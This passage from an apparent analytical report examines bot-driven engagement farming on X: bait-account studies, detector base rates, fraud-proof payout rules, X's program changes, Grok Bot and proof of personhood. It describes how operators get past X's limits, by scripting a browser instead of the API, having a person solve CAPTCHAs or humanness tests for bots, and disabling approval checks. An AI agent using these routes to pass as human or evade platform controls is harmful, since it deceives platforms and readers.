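Qiao and colleagues tested this by reversing the direction of randomly chosen replies. Accuracy fell at first, then recovered as they reversed more. But random reversals are a poor substitute for people deciding whether to answer. The problem is especially serious for paid accounts, because a reply farm exists to get answers from people and, if it succeeds, will have the connections that BotSim's bots lacked.

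BotSim is better suited to testing detectors that rely on text or profiles. The researchers know which accounts are bots, whereas people labelling real accounts have to guess. The data can therefore show that a detector fails against well-disguised accounts, but not how a farm would earn money, how real users would treat it, or how it would change tactics after a suspension.

### Setting a trap

Researchers can post bait and wait for bots to respond instead of searching for them. In *TBTrackerX*, a study for the NDSS security conference in February 2026, Akhtar, Masood and colleagues ran a bait account on X for 30 days in March 2024. The account posted short requests such as "I need help with my metamask account" (MetaMask is a cryptocurrency wallet). Each post contained one of ten trigger words and a meaningless number. The researchers never answered anyone.

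The posts drew 4,452 replies from 2,647 accounts. Some posed as technical support and gave victims an email address to contact. Others sold drugs or pirated television, or promised gifts of money. Harmless triggers such as "logo" and "essay" attracted 247 accounts that mostly offered design or writing services.

Akhtar and colleagues compared pairs of replies by meaning and by shared words. About half of the pairs scored between 0.95 and 0.97 for similarity of meaning, where 1 is the maximum, but up to 95 per cent scored below 0.30 for shared words. The accounts evidently said the same thing in many different ways, which defeats a filter for repeated text. The high scores for meaning are less remarkable because the harmless accounts' replies also mostly scored above 0.90.

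Reply timing varied with the type of scam. More than three-quarters of the accounts promising gifts posted bursts of at least five replies with no more than 15 seconds between them, while more than 80 per cent of the fake support accounts left gaps of five minutes or longer. A rule against rapid replies would therefore catch most of the first group but miss most of the second.

The contact details were a stronger clue. In the fake support replies, 20 contacts were each promoted by at least ten accounts, while no two of the harmless accounts shared a contact. Operators can keep changing the wording of a scam, but they still have to give victims a way to reach them. The equivalent for a payout farm is the bank account that receives the payments, which only the platform and its payment companies can see.

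By the end of December 2024, X had suspended 57 per cent of the accounts selling illicit products, 65 per cent of those promising gifts and 67 per cent of the fake support accounts, compared with 13 per cent of the harmless group. Another 640 malicious accounts were still active, although most had stopped posting by August.

These figures do not measure X's accuracy very well. The researchers classed accounts as malicious partly by which trigger word they answered, and partly relied on suspensions as evidence that accounts were bots. Reviewers judged 4 per cent of the accounts that remained active to be human. The 13 per cent of the harmless group that X suspended may include false positives and accounts that broke X's rules.

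It is unclear whether the accounts used language models. Two text detectors flagged 72 and 84 per cent of the fake support accounts as likely users of AI, but they also flagged 71 and 77 per cent of the harmless accounts. The replies were in the same language as the bait post, but a translation program could also have produced that result. About half of the fake support replies put the email address in brackets, as if a program had inserted it into a template. A template with interchangeable phrases would explain much of what the researchers saw.

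The operators of most of these accounts wanted victims' money and had no apparent interest in X's payouts. A reply farmer looking for views would ignore a bait account that nobody reads. Bait accounts could still attract tools that search for keywords, such as those that answer posts about new software, and researchers could easily repeat the method. But it would reveal only the accounts that took the bait, and researchers could infer little from their number about how many others existed.

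The study also shows how quickly a detector can go out of date. A detector trained on the accounts promising gifts caught only 24 per cent of the fake support accounts. When the researchers added 1 per cent of the new type to its training data, it caught 73 per cent. Traps may be most useful for supplying examples of new types.

### What X's classifiers can see

X has more data than any outside researcher. It has the device and payment records it cited in the London case, can see which accounts a user viewed without reacting, and can compare new accounts with those it has already suspended.

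X has disclosed little about how its classifiers use this information. It uses Grok to find posts that solicit engagement, which doesn't require determining whether a person or a machine wrote them.

General chatbots have made the harder judgement poorly in tests. Given only the text of BotSim's accounts, GPT-4 Turbo classified 39 per cent correctly without examples and 71 per cent with five. Newer models may do better, and X could give Grok much more than text, but X has not published figures that would show whether Grok does better.

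A platform's mistakes can also be much larger than a researcher's. In March 2026, a filter error at X wrongly flagged accounts for about 12 hours. Such a fault can affect many people at once, so an error rate that X measured in an ordinary week would not reflect the risk. If a faulty filter led directly to suspensions at the rate Bier reported in April, X would suspend about 150,000 accounts in 12 hours.

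### Why accurate detectors flag so many people

Suppose a platform has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 2 per cent are automated. A detector that catches 95 per cent of automated accounts (its sensitivity) flags 19,000 of the 20,000. If its false positive rate is 1 per cent, it also flags 9,800 of the 980,000 genuine accounts. Of the 28,800 accounts it flags, about 66 per cent are automated and the rest belong to people.

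The detector is right about 99 per cent of genuine users, but there are 49 times as many of them as there are bots. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem. The share of correct flags depends heavily on the false positive rate and on how common automated accounts are:

| Situation | Automated accounts flagged | Genuine accounts flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 19,000 | 9,800 | 66% |
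| False positive rate of 5% | 19,000 | 49,000 | 28% |
| False positive rate of 0.1% | 19,000 | 980 | 95% |
| 10% of accounts automated | 95,000 | 9,000 | 91% |

A false positive rate of 5 per cent is not unusual for text detectors. *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Performance Guarantees* (2026) uses it as the default setting for its detector, though users can choose a lower one. That rate may suit somebody checking a single document, but it is too high for a platform scanning a million accounts, because it could wrongly flag up to 50,000 of them.

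Katyal's results also depend on the share of bots in the sample. Bots made up 43 per cent of the sample, and 93 per cent of the accounts flagged by the history-based detector were bots. The published figures imply a false positive rate of about 5 per cent. On a platform where 2 per cent of accounts were automated, only about 26 per cent of the detector's flags would be correct.

How well human review corrects false flags depends on what the reviewers see. Suppose they read only the posts and correctly judge 55 per cent of automated accounts and 55 per cent of genuine ones. Of the 28,800 flagged accounts in the original example, they would confirm 14,860 as automated, of which 10,450 would be automated and 4,410 genuine. The share of automated accounts would rise only from 66 per cent of those flagged to 70 per cent of those confirmed, and reviewers would clear 45 per cent of the flagged automated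 accounts.

Checking the flagged accounts with a second detector that uses different evidence could give much better results. If it confirmed 90 per cent of the automated accounts and only 5 per cent of the genuine ones, 17,100 bots and 490 people would remain flagged, and about 97 per cent of those flags would be correct. This works only if the two detectors make different mistakes. A timing detector and a network detector might well both flag a person who posts constantly at regular hours, and a check of payment records would then be more useful than another look at behaviour.

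### Withholding payment or suspending the account

How sure a platform needs to be depends on what it does next. Let p be the chance that a flagged account is automated, B the benefit of acting against an automated account, and C the harm of acting against a genuine one. Acting does more good than harm on average if:

p × B > (1 − p) × C

which is the same as:

p > C / (B + C)

If wrongly suspending a person does nine times as much harm as suspending a bot does good, the platform should suspend an account only when it is more than 90 per cent likely to be automated. If wrongly delaying a payment does half as much harm as stopping a bot's payment does good, the platform should delay payment when that likelihood is more than one third. At the original detector's 66 per cent, the platform could reasonably delay payments but should not suspend accounts without further evidence.

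Delaying a payment does less harm than suspending an account because the platform can undo the delay. The user can still post and talk to friends, and the platform can set the money aside and pay it after a review. A suspended user loses contact with followers immediately, and some of those followers will not return. Trokhymovych and colleagues say that nobody should use their detector to ban accounts automatically, and that a person should review any punishment.

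X can also wait for better evidence before deciding whether to pay an account. It pays every two weeks, and in that time a busy reply account will publish far more than 20 posts, the number at which text detection worked well. To protect readers from spam, however, X has to act within hours, when it may have only a few posts to judge.

Missing an automated account does more harm in a payment check than in a suspension system. X can still suspend a bot it missed earlier, but money already paid to the operator may be hard to recover, as the 125 American bank accounts in the Texas case suggest. A payment check should therefore miss as few farms as possible, even if it delays payments to a larger number of honest creators, while a suspension system should put more weight on avoiding false positives.

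Platforms can expect a higher share of automated accounts among those they are about to pay than among all accounts, because payouts attract engagement farmers. If 20 per cent of 10,000 applicants were automated, a detector that catches 95 per cent of automated accounts and wrongly flags 1 per cent of genuine ones would flag 1,900 automated applicants and 80 genuine ones, so about 96 per cent of its flags would be correct.

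Withholding payment doesn't stop accounts that earn money elsewhere, such as the scammers in the honeytrap study or reply accounts seeking promotion work. The platform has to remove these accounts or show their posts to fewer people, and doing either by mistake causes more harm than withholding payment by mistake.

Even a temporary hold becomes serious if it happens repeatedly. With a 1 per cent false positive rate and 26 payments a year, an honest creator would have a 23 per cent chance of at least one wrongful hold if each check were independent. But a creator's unusual habits would probably trigger the detector each time, so fewer creators would be affected, but some would have almost every payment held. The platform could exempt creators whom a reviewer had cleared, though exempt accounts would then be worth more to buyers.

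## Changing what platforms pay for

A platform that cannot tell which accounts are automated can still change its payout rule so that running them earns less. Ghosh and colleagues showed how a bot on a streaming service can earn more than its subscription fee, and worked out which rules would prevent this. X has relied more on trial and error, making several smaller changes before replacing its whole scheme in September 2026.

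### Three tests for a payout rule

Ghosh and colleagues assume that a subscription service cannot distinguish fake users and artists from real ones, so its payment rule must treat them all alike. They set three axioms for this rule. It is fraud-proof if adding fake subscribers can never raise the earnings of an operator's own artists by more than those subscribers' fees. It is bribery-proof if the same limit holds when the operator pays existing subscribers' fees in return for deciding what they play, a practice that lets streaming farms get around strict checks on new accounts. It is Sybil-proof if artists cannot raise their total earnings by splitting into several accounts or merging into one.

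Platforms can easily violate Sybil-proofness by accident. Suppose a service divided each listener's fee equally among the artists that listener had played. If a listener played three artists, each would get a third of the fee, but one of them could get half by spreading the same songs over two accounts.

The pro-rata rule divides subscription revenue according to each creator's share of total plays. It is Sybil-proof, meaning that creators can't earn more by splitting their work across several accounts. But it is neither fraud-proof nor bribery-proof. Creators can profit by adding fake subscribers or by bribing real ones, because a subscriber pays a fixed fee but gains more influence over how the pool is divided with every play.

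A service might try to find the culprits afterwards in its own records. Ghosh and colleagues define this task as finding a small group of artists who gained much more from some set of subscribers than those subscribers paid in fees, and they prove that it is NP-hard. The service has to consider groups because an operator can spread the plays over several artists. There are about 260 billion trillion ways to choose ten artists from a thousand, and for each choice the service must also work out which subscribers might be fake. Even a solution would not prove fraud, because a band with a few obsessive fans produces the same pattern.

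### Limiting each listener's influence

The simplest fraud-proof rule keeps each subscriber's money separate. If a service passes on 70 per cent of its income, it divides 70 per cent of each subscriber's fee among the artists that subscriber played, in proportion to the plays. A bot's operator can then recover at most 70 per cent of the bot's fee. Ghosh and colleagues call this rule UserProp. Its drawback is that some plays are worth far more than others. Somebody who pays $10 and plays one song all month sends $7 to that song's artist, while a play by a heavy listener may be worth a fraction of a cent.

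Their own rule, ScaledUserProp, is a compromise. With the subscription fee set at 1, a subscriber who plays T songs contributes:

min(γ × T, 1)

The service sets γ, the value of a play, so that subscribers' contributions add up to the amount it has promised to pay out. It then divides each subscriber's contribution among the artists they played. Light listeners contribute less than their fee, and the service keeps the rest as commission. Heavy listeners may contribute up to their whole fee.

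Suppose a service has two subscribers who each pay $10, and it pays out $14 of the $20. One subscriber is a person who plays an honest musician's songs 100 times, and the other is a bot that plays its operator's songs 900 times.

| Rule | Honest musician receives | Operator receives | Operator's profit after the bot's fee | Highest pay per play ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-rata | $1.40 | $12.60 | $2.60 | 1 |
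| UserProp | $7.00 | $7.00 | −$3.00 | 9 |
| ScaledUserProp | $4.00 | $10.00 | $0 | 3.6 |

Under ScaledUserProp, γ comes to 4 cents a play. The person's 100 plays send $4 to the honest musician. The bot's 900 plays would send $36, but the limit reduces this to $10. The operator gets back only the fee and still has to pay for the songs and the software.

UserProp penalizes this operator more and protects the musician better. Under ScaledUserProp, the bot cuts the musician's earnings from $7 to $4, and the service keeps the other $3 as extra commission. A fraud-proof rule removes the operator's profit but not necessarily all of the harm. An operator with another reason to inflate the plays, such as making a song look popular, might still run the bot.

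In return, ScaledUserProp makes pay per play more even. Ghosh and colleagues also prove that no fraud-proof rule can guarantee roughly even pay per play, because if every play were worth about the same, a bot that played enough songs would earn more than its fee.

They tested how unevenly each rule would pay artists, using the listening histories of about 583,000 people, which covered 439,000 artists and 27 billion plays. For each rule, they compared the highest and lowest pay per play among artists. ScaledUserProp was the most even of the three fraud-proof rules they tried, except when the service passed on nearly all of its income, which makes the rule almost the same as UserProp. It greatly reduced the highest payments per play, which went to artists with occasional listeners, but did less to raise the lowest, which went to artists with devoted fans. It also did best on simulated data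 with 10,000 listeners and 1,000 artists. None of these tests included an attack by bots, so only the proof supports the claim that the rule resists fraud.

### Why a social media feed is different

The proof depends on every user paying a fee. Suppose a free service earns $5 a month from the advertisements it shows each user, and passes 70 per cent of that to the creators the user viewed. A fake user would bring its operator $3.50 a month and cost nothing in fees. Advertisers would be providing that money to show advertisements to a program. Ghosh and colleagues leave services funded partly by advertising to later research.

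They also assume that real users behave the same whether or not there are fake ones. This is a fair approximation if people choose their own songs. On X, a ranking system chooses most of what people see in the main feed, and it may promote a post because of its early reactions. An operator could therefore lose money on fake reactions but profit from the real readers they bring in, as the London bitcoin accounts may have done.

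The model concerns fake audiences, so it also does not cover generated posts that real people choose to read. A platform that removed every fake view would still pay the operator of a popular automated account.

X could still adopt the central idea, since it counts views only from paying subscribers. It could cap the payouts generated by each subscriber's views at the price of their subscription. A fake viewer on the $3 plan could then generate at most $3 a month, however many posts it scrolled through. X has not published its payout formula, so it may already do something similar.

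### How X patched revenue sharing

X's first scheme paid users for advertisements shown among the replies to their posts, so they could earn money by starting arguments. *One of X's most notorious ragebaiters* (Roytburg, 2026) profiled Robby Lefkowitz, who had earned $80,000 from X, typically between $3,000 and $10,000 a month. Lefkowitz said he stood by about 80 per cent of his posts and made the rest more provocative to "get the people going".

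X first gave weight to views in subscribers' main feeds and then, from September, paid only for those views, so a view of a reply under someone else's post now earns nothing. That removes one reason to run a reply bot, but Akdogan (2026), in *X Original Content Rewards*, a guide from a company that sells tools for managing X accounts, points out that replies can still attract followers. Those followers' later views do count, and companies may still pay a popular account for promotion.

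In January X banned InfoFi apps, which removed an outside source of payment. In March it introduced a rule that anyone who posted a video of an armed conflict without disclosing that it was AI-generated would lose payments for 90 days, and permanently after another offence. The rule covered only war videos, and an operator could comply by adding a label.

Bier also planned in March to give more weight to views from a creator's own region. A person abroad who wrote about American politics for American readers would have earned less from them than an American writing the same posts. Elon Musk, X's owner, paused the plan, as Indicator reported. Social Media Today says he did so after some of his favourite users complained. The Next Web's *X shuts down revenue sharing on September 7* still described the change as if it had taken effect, and linked it to reports that people abroad were running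 dozens of popular pro-Trump accounts. X's new terms do not mention regional weighting.

The plan would probably have hurt operators like the Hanoi ones X had sued, at least until they borrowed American identities. It would also have hurt honest creators whose readers live abroad, especially in countries where few people subscribe to X. Without it, an operator anywhere can still earn the most by writing for the countries with the most subscribers.

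In April X cut payments to aggregators, accounts that mostly repost other people's material. Bier said X was testing tools to identify the original author of a post and give them part of the revenue, according to MediaPost's *X Prioritizes Original Content By Cutting Aggregator Payouts*. Sharing revenue this way is better than only refusing to pay the copier, because it also pays the author whose work attracted the views.

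Some users thought cutting aggregator payouts would backfire. *X slashes aggregator payouts to boost original creators* quotes an objection that original creators would "never blow up" if large accounts lost the incentive to share their work. Another user, who mixed original posts with occasional reposts, asked whether this made him an aggregator. The question was reasonable because reposts had long been one of the main measures of success on X, as Gutelle observes in *X replaces revenue sharing model with new program centered around original content*.

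X tightened the rules again in July. It said it would remove from the scheme anyone who asked for engagement three or more times, for example by promising to follow everyone who replied, and would consider suspending their account. It also became better at recognising copies disguised with a watermark or a new introduction, and credited the paid impressions on these to the original uploader. Hutchinson quotes Bier as saying that X had found 1.5 million stolen posts in one payment cycle.

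That is only roughly 0.03 per cent of the posts in a two-week cycle, since X users publish about 350 million posts a day. The proportion among paid accounts must have been higher, but X did not give it. X also removed nearly 4,000 accounts from payouts in July. If those accounts had published all the stolen posts, each would have averaged about 27 a day, so the copying was probably spread over many more accounts.

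All of these checks for copying compare a post with earlier ones, so they don't catch a language model that writes a new post every time. If an operator had switched from stealing jokes to generating them, there would have been no original uploader for the platform to pay instead.

### Original Content Rewards

X replaced revenue sharing with the Original Content Rewards Program, which has stricter content rules and requires everyone to apply, including existing members. Revenue sharing stopped taking new members on 7 August and ended on 7 September. The next day, X began opening the new program to existing members, who did not have to repeat the identity check.

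Making everyone apply for payment may be the most useful change. Under the old scheme, X had to find farms among accounts it was already paying. Now an account earns nothing until X approves it.

X requires applicants to have a full Premium subscription, 500 verified followers and 500,000 impressions in the main feed from verified users within 90 days. It promises a decision within three business days and allows one appeal. Under its August terms, people who lost the appeal had to wait 90 days to apply again. By late November the wait was 42 days, according to Akdogan.

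Even after approval, X pays nothing for copied posts, lightly edited copies or compilations that add little. It also excludes posts that are only about making money on X, and posts to which users have attached a correction through Community Notes, X's system for adding context. This last rule will miss many false posts, because X shows a note only if contributors with opposing political views agree on it. Social Media Today cites a Bloomberg analysis in which fewer than a tenth of submitted notes ever appeared.

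X's creator product lead, Allegra Jacchia, told Digiday that the aim was to "focus on quality over quantity" (Mercante, 2026, *X creates a new revenue model for creators*). But once a post passes the originality rule, X still pays according to how many subscribers saw it. A provocative post can qualify if the people posting it wrote it themselves. Lefkowitz's posts might well qualify, provided they weren't misleading or abusive.

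Using fake followers to meet the entry requirements would cost more than the price of the cheapest plan suggests because, as Akdogan notes, that plan does not include a verification badge. At the $8 rate, 500 verified followers would cost at least $4,000 a month. If each follower saw 11 of an account's posts a day, the account would get about 500,000 impressions in 90 days. If ten accounts shared the same followers, three months of subscriptions would cost $1,200 per account, which would not stop a well-funded farm.

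### The first three months

X appears to have published nothing that shows whether the new programme reduced automated posting. It has not said how many people applied, how many it rejected, or how many of the accounts it now pays turned out to be automated.

X also made two smaller changes. It shortened the wait after a rejection from 90 to 42 days, perhaps because it had turned away too many good creators or needed more applicants. In November it also began recruiting video makers. *X launches new bonus program for video creators* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes the Video Kickstart Bonus, an invitation-only trial that pays people who post 15 original vertical videos on 15 different days within about a month and gives them faster entry to Original Content Rewards.

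The bonus depends on the number of videos, so fake views would not help anyone earn it. But a person with a video model could produce 15 clips in an afternoon and schedule them. X relies on selective invitations to prevent this, much as Kaito did when it replaced its open leaderboards with selected creators.

X may have trouble attracting the creators it wants. Before the launch, Mercante spoke to five people who buy advertising, manage creators or run online media companies, and most said X had not been a priority for them. If professional creators stay away and farms keep applying, farms will make up a larger share of applicants.

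Even good figures on bots would be hard to interpret, because in October X also began testing whether flagged accounts had a person behind them. A fall in automated posting that autumn could have come from those tests or from the new programme. Total posting had already dropped from 500 million posts a day in 2023 to about 350 million in May 2026, months before the programme began. Comparing similar accounts just above and just below the entry threshold would be more informative, but only X has the data to do this.

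### Small creators and the cost of review

The new threshold of 500,000 impressions is a tenth of the old requirement of five million in three months, but it counts only impressions from verified accounts. Whether it is easier to meet therefore depends on who reads a creator's posts. Fewer than 1 per cent of X users subscribe to Premium, according to Social Media Today. If subscribers supplied 1 per cent of a creator's impressions, the creator would need 50 million in total to meet the new threshold, ten times the old requirement. If they supplied 10 per cent, the two thresholds would be equal.

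Subscribers probably use X more than other people do, so their share of impressions is likely to be well above 1 per cent. That share must also vary by subject. Somebody who writes about AI start-ups may have many readers who pay for X, while somebody who posts local history in Portuguese may have too few to ever qualify, even if their posts are popular, original and written without AI.

Reviewing applications costs money too. If 100,000 people applied at once and each application took ten minutes, X would need almost 700 full-time reviewers to answer within three business days. X can spread the applications out or have Grok examine them first. But a reviewer sees only what the applicant has posted so far, so an operator could write carefully by hand until X approved the account, then automate or sell it.

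*Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (Cao, 2026) describes how reviewing reports became too much work at cURL, an open-source software project that paid people for reporting security flaws. In 2025 about 20 per cent of the reports were AI-generated, and only about 5 per cent of all reports were valid. Volunteers therefore had to read roughly 20 reports to find one real flaw, and the maintainer considered ending the payments.

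### What counts as original

X defines original content as something "written, filmed, designed, or produced" by a person in their own voice. It excludes posts "created or posted using automated means". Applied literally, this rule would exclude even an essay that someone wrote themselves and scheduled to post later.

It is also unclear how far the exclusion applies to AI. Social Media Today noted that a generated image is technically produced by automated means, but that X had not mentioned AI there. The March rule on war videos, in the same terms, suggests a narrower reading. X would have little reason to ask creators to label some AI-generated videos if all of them were ineligible, although the rule carries a heavier penalty than losing payment for one post.

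Readers cannot be relied on to tell whether a person wrote a post by how authentic it sounds. Indicator describes a study that compared 520 answers by guests on *Question Time*, a BBC political debate programme, with answers that a language model wrote in the guests' names. A representative sample of Britons judged the imitations more authentic, coherent and relevant. Indicator notes that the comparison was a little unfair, because live speech tends to look stilted in writing. But posts on X are written to begin with, so this problem does not arise when a model imitates them.

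### Equal pay for disclosed AI content

YouTube, by contrast, tells creators that disclosing AI use does not limit a video's audience or its eligibility for payment, and Spotify says that responsible disclosure is not a reason to rank a song lower, as Cao reports. YouTube can still refuse to pay for mass-produced videos, but it does so because they are repetitive.

One argument for this policy is that the audience gets the same video whichever tool made it. A person with a good story and no camera crew can now make a film that people enjoy, and the platform seems to have little reason to pay less for it than for a dull film shot with a camera.

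Equal pay also makes honest labelling more likely, because far fewer people would have a financial reason to lie. Suppose instead that a platform pays nothing for disclosed AI content, and that it catches one in five undisclosed videos and withholds the payment. If a video would earn $100, an operator who hides the use of AI earns $80 on average, and one who discloses it earns nothing. The platform would also have to fine the operator $400 for each video it caught before hiding stopped being profitable.

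Snapchat limited distribution instead. In August it banned AI-generated videos from recommendations in Spotlight, its feed of short videos, to protect human creators from being drowned out, according to The Next Web. Like a ban on payment, this gives creators a reason to hide their use of AI, since videos that the feed doesn't recommend will reach few people.

Cao argues that paying without regard to how somebody made the content will gradually drive out work that takes years of learning. In Cao's model, a platform checks where a piece of work came from only if:

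g × Δq > c

Here g is how reliably a check can tell the two kinds of work apart, from 0 to 1, Δq is how much more the skilled human work is worth, and c is the cost of a check. Suppose an expert's essay is worth $10 to a platform and a generated one $5, a check costs $2, and g is 0.3. Checking gains the platform $1.50 on average, which is less than the $2 cost, so the platform doesn't check.

The platform then pays everybody the average value, which is $7.50 if experts write half the essays. An expert who needs $8 to cover the cost of an essay stops writing, the average falls towards $5, and experts with lower costs leave too. Generated essays cost almost nothing, so their producers stay. Better models make this worse because their text has fewer obvious mistakes and is harder to tell from an expert's, which lowers g.

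The argument depends on human work being worth more than generated work. If readers valued the two essays equally, paying the same for both would not shortchange them, though society might still lose people with expertise. Cao's evidence about content platforms is mainly their policies on labels and payment, and it includes no count of creators who have given up. Platforms also don't pay the same amount for every post. An expert whose essays attract more readers than generated ones will earn more, so the danger is greatest where readers can't see the difference until later, as with medical advice or a news report that turns out to be false.

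Cao suggests that checking records of how somebody produced a work could be more reliable than examining the finished text. The Commonwealth Short Story Prize had to try this in 2026, after people accused its Caribbean regional winner of using AI. Pangram, a commercial detector, had labelled the story "100% AI-generated". The foundation that runs the prize had asked shortlisted authors for drafts, outlines and other signs of how the work developed, and was satisfied with what it received. Indicator reported that the author later won the overall prize.

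A prize jury can ask a few finalists for their drafts to check that they wrote their work, but X would have to ask a great many people, whose posts may have taken two minutes to write and left no drafts. A language model can also produce convincing drafts as easily as it can produce the post.

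## Holding operators and agents to account

To hold somebody responsible for an account, a platform needs to know who controls it and who receives the money, but not whether a person, a script or a language model wrote the posts. Several companies hold part of this information, because an agent that earns money from posts usually depends on a model, software that runs the model, a platform account and a way to get paid.

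| Party | What it can see | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Instructions, drafts, number of requests, customer's billing details | Whether anyone posted the drafts, and what they earned |
| Maker of the agent software | Schedules, sites visited, approvals given | Agents that run on the operator's own computer |
| Platform | Posts, devices, followers, accounts that act together | The instructions, and who is behind a borrowed name |
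| Payment company | Legal names, bank accounts, transfers | What the payee did to earn the money |

### What X allows

In February 2026, X warned that an account risked suspension if no human was "tapping on the screen". Taken literally, this would ban automated earthquake alerts and sports scores. X's *Automation rules*, updated in April, are more lenient. They allow automated posts for information, entertainment or novelty, and let one developer run several accounts for different purposes, such as announcing when the Hubble telescope passes over different cities.

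X restricts automated replies much more. A program may reply only to people who have asked to hear from it, for example by mentioning its account. It may not search for keywords and reply to the strangers it finds, which is how many reply guy tools work. A bot that writes its replies with AI also needs X's written approval in advance, and X forbids automated likes.

X requires automated accounts to use its API and may permanently suspend anyone who uses a program to click buttons on the website instead. Developers must also label automated accounts, name the operator in the profile and link each bot to an account that a person manages. Whether X permits an automated account therefore depends mostly on consent, labelling and use of the API, and much less on whether a model wrote the text.

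X enforces the reply rule in the API. According to Roboin's *X cracks down on engagement-farming AI slop with API reply limits* (2026), since February the API has rejected a reply unless the original author has mentioned the replying account or quoted one of its posts. Bier described this as closing "the front door", the first step in a plan named "Operation Kill the bots". PiunikaWeb (2026) predicted that the reply guy strategy would stop working for anyone who did not type their own replies.

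That was too optimistic, since five months later X found 42,000 accounts still automating replies. Their operators had probably switched to programs that control a browser, whose activity looks much more like a person's to X. OpenTweet, a company that sells posting software, adds in *Does Grok Post to X?* (2026) that customers with an Enterprise contract are exempt from the limit.

The API's prices don't deter engagement farming much either. OpenTweet puts them at 1.5 cents per post, or 20 cents if the post contains a link. At the illustrative rate of $1 per thousand counted views, a post without a link needs only 15 views to cover its fee. The higher price for links is a bigger problem for scammers who want to send readers to another site.

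### What Grok Bot may do

In August 2026, SpaceXAI, which develops Grok and has the same owner as X, launched a service that is in tension with the rule about tapping on the screen. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026) describes "always-on agents" with their own computer in the cloud. The agents sign in to websites as a person would, including sites with no convenient API, and can repeat a task on a schedule. One employee quoted in the announcement trusted a bot to run a workflow "forever" without checking its work.

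The official connection on X is much more limited. Tech Dev Notes' *xAI Website* (2026) recorded that since 29 August users have been able to link their X accounts to Grok Bot, which can then search posts, read their timelines and check their mentions. OpenTweet found in September that the connection could not post, reply or schedule anything. OpenTweet sells a way round this restriction, so it had an interest in pointing it out, but SpaceXAI's announcement also listed only ways of reading.

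A user could instead tell the bot to open X in its browser, type a post and publish it. OpenTweet says this works but warns that X may recognise the session as automated. X's rules against scripting the website make no exception for Grok Bot, but they were last updated before it launched. It is therefore unclear whether X would suspend a paying customer for using its sister company's product this way.

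A person can have Grok Bot draft a post and then publish it by hand. That satisfies the rule about tapping, although X might still refuse to pay for the post.

Grok Bot's Auto Review check determines whether each action can go ahead or needs the user's approval. SpaceXAI's *Approvals, security, and privacy* explains that most actions run without the user's approval. It advises users to require approval for publishing, but they can also tell the bot to allow an action automatically, or switch Auto Review off. Auto Review therefore helps protect users from a bot that misunderstands them, but does little to stop a user who wants the bot to publish spam on X.

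Grok Bot's handling of CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep programs out, shows the limits of X's October test of humanness. When the bot encounters one, it hands control of its computer to the user, who solves the puzzle and tells the bot to continue. If X's test also lets a person step in for the bot and takes a minute, an operator with 100 flagged accounts could pass it for all of them in under two hours. To prevent this, X would need to verify that a different person took the test for each account.

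If a bot breaks X's rules, the user cannot easily blame the software. Cursor, the company that handles Grok Bot's accounts, makes the customer solely responsible under its *Grok Bot Terms* for everything a bot does, including actions it starts by itself within the access it was given. The customer is also solely responsible for complying with other companies' terms. This contract doesn't bind X, but it means there is a named customer X or a court could turn to. Cursor can also disable a bot's actions if they violate Cursor's policies.

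SpaceXAI may find it easier than most to notice a farm on its service. All of a user's bots share one cloud computer, so a user who ran 50 X accounts through them would sign in to all 50 from the same machine. An operator could avoid this by paying for several subscriptions or by running free agent software at home.

*X launches Grok Bot rewards program to showcase AI utility* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes a small pilot in which X pays selected creators when other people use the Grok Bot templates they share. A creator could try to inflate usage with fake users, but X invites the participants, and fake users would be expensive if each needed a paid subscription.

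### Proving that an account belongs to a person

Proof of personhood is a way to show that an account belongs to a unique human without necessarily revealing who they are. Maria Borge and colleagues proposed it in a 2017 paper, *Proof-of-Personhood*, as a fairer basis for cryptocurrencies than rewarding whoever owns the most computers. People would gather in one place, and each would register one cryptographic key before leaving. Since nobody can attend twice at once, each person would get only one key. Participants could later prove that their key was on the list of registered keys without revealing which one it was.

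In *Personhood credentials* (2024), Steven Adler and colleagues adapted the idea to an internet where AI can imitate people. A trusted issuer, perhaps a government, would check that somebody is a real person and give them one credential. The credential would produce a different pseudonym for each website, but always the same one for that site. X could therefore see that two accounts had the same owner, or that someone it had banned was trying to return, without learning the person's name. X and TikTok could not match their users by comparing pseudonyms.

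Requiring a credential for each account would limit how many accounts one person could run. An operator with 100 accounts would need 100 people to lend their credentials, and would have to find a new person whenever X banned one. The credential wouldn't show who wrote a post, because a person with one can let a model do all the writing.

In the earlier break-even example, half of an operator's accounts survived each fortnight and each survivor had to earn $17. If every replacement account now needs a new person, who charges $15, the cost of replacing an account rises from $5 to $20, and the break-even payout rises from $17 to $32. A farm whose accounts earn $20 each would then lose money, but one whose accounts earn $50 each would still make a profit.

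Critics worry about privacy and the power of credential issuers. According to Indicator, Renée DiResta, who studies online manipulation, argues that proof of personhood is "constitutional infrastructure" because it will shape who can speak, trade and be trusted online. A government that issued the only accepted credential could silence a critic by refusing to renew it. People without documents or a suitable phone could lose access even if nobody meant to exclude them.

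Adler and colleagues' design addresses part of this objection. The issuer could not see where people used their credentials, and people could choose between several issuers. But each additional issuer weakens the limit on accounts. If X accepted credentials from five issuers that did not compare their lists, one person could open five accounts. Cryptography also can't stop websites from demanding a credential for things people can now do anonymously, such as reading.

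The privacy objection is much weaker for payouts. X already requires a creator's legal identity before it pays, so enforcing a limit on the number of paid accounts per person would reveal almost nothing new. People could still post anonymously. One man allegedly received the payouts for three of the London bitcoin accounts, so such a limit might have caught them early.

### Identifying agents

An alternative is to identify the agents, which Alan Chan and colleagues proposed in *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), along with monitoring agents as they work and logging what they do. An agent would carry an identifier so that websites could recognize it as a machine. The identifier could also link to information about the system and the person responsible for it, so a website would know whom to contact if the agent caused trouble.

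X's *Manage bot accounts with the Chat API* describes accounts that have no password and act only through an access token, a long code that works like a key. Each account displays the label "Automated by" followed by its owner's name. A project can have one such bot by default, and its owner can cancel the token at any time. But the token only lets a bot read posts, upload media and exchange private messages. These bots could not farm impressions because they can't publish posts.

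Bots that do publish can carry X's older "automated" label, which shows readers that a program runs the account. Readers can infer much less from a missing label, because an operator who wants a bot to pass as a person will not add one. Platforms could give operators a reason to identify their agents by letting labelled bots do more than unlabelled ones. X's payout scheme does the opposite, since labelling an account as automated presumably disqualifies it from payment.

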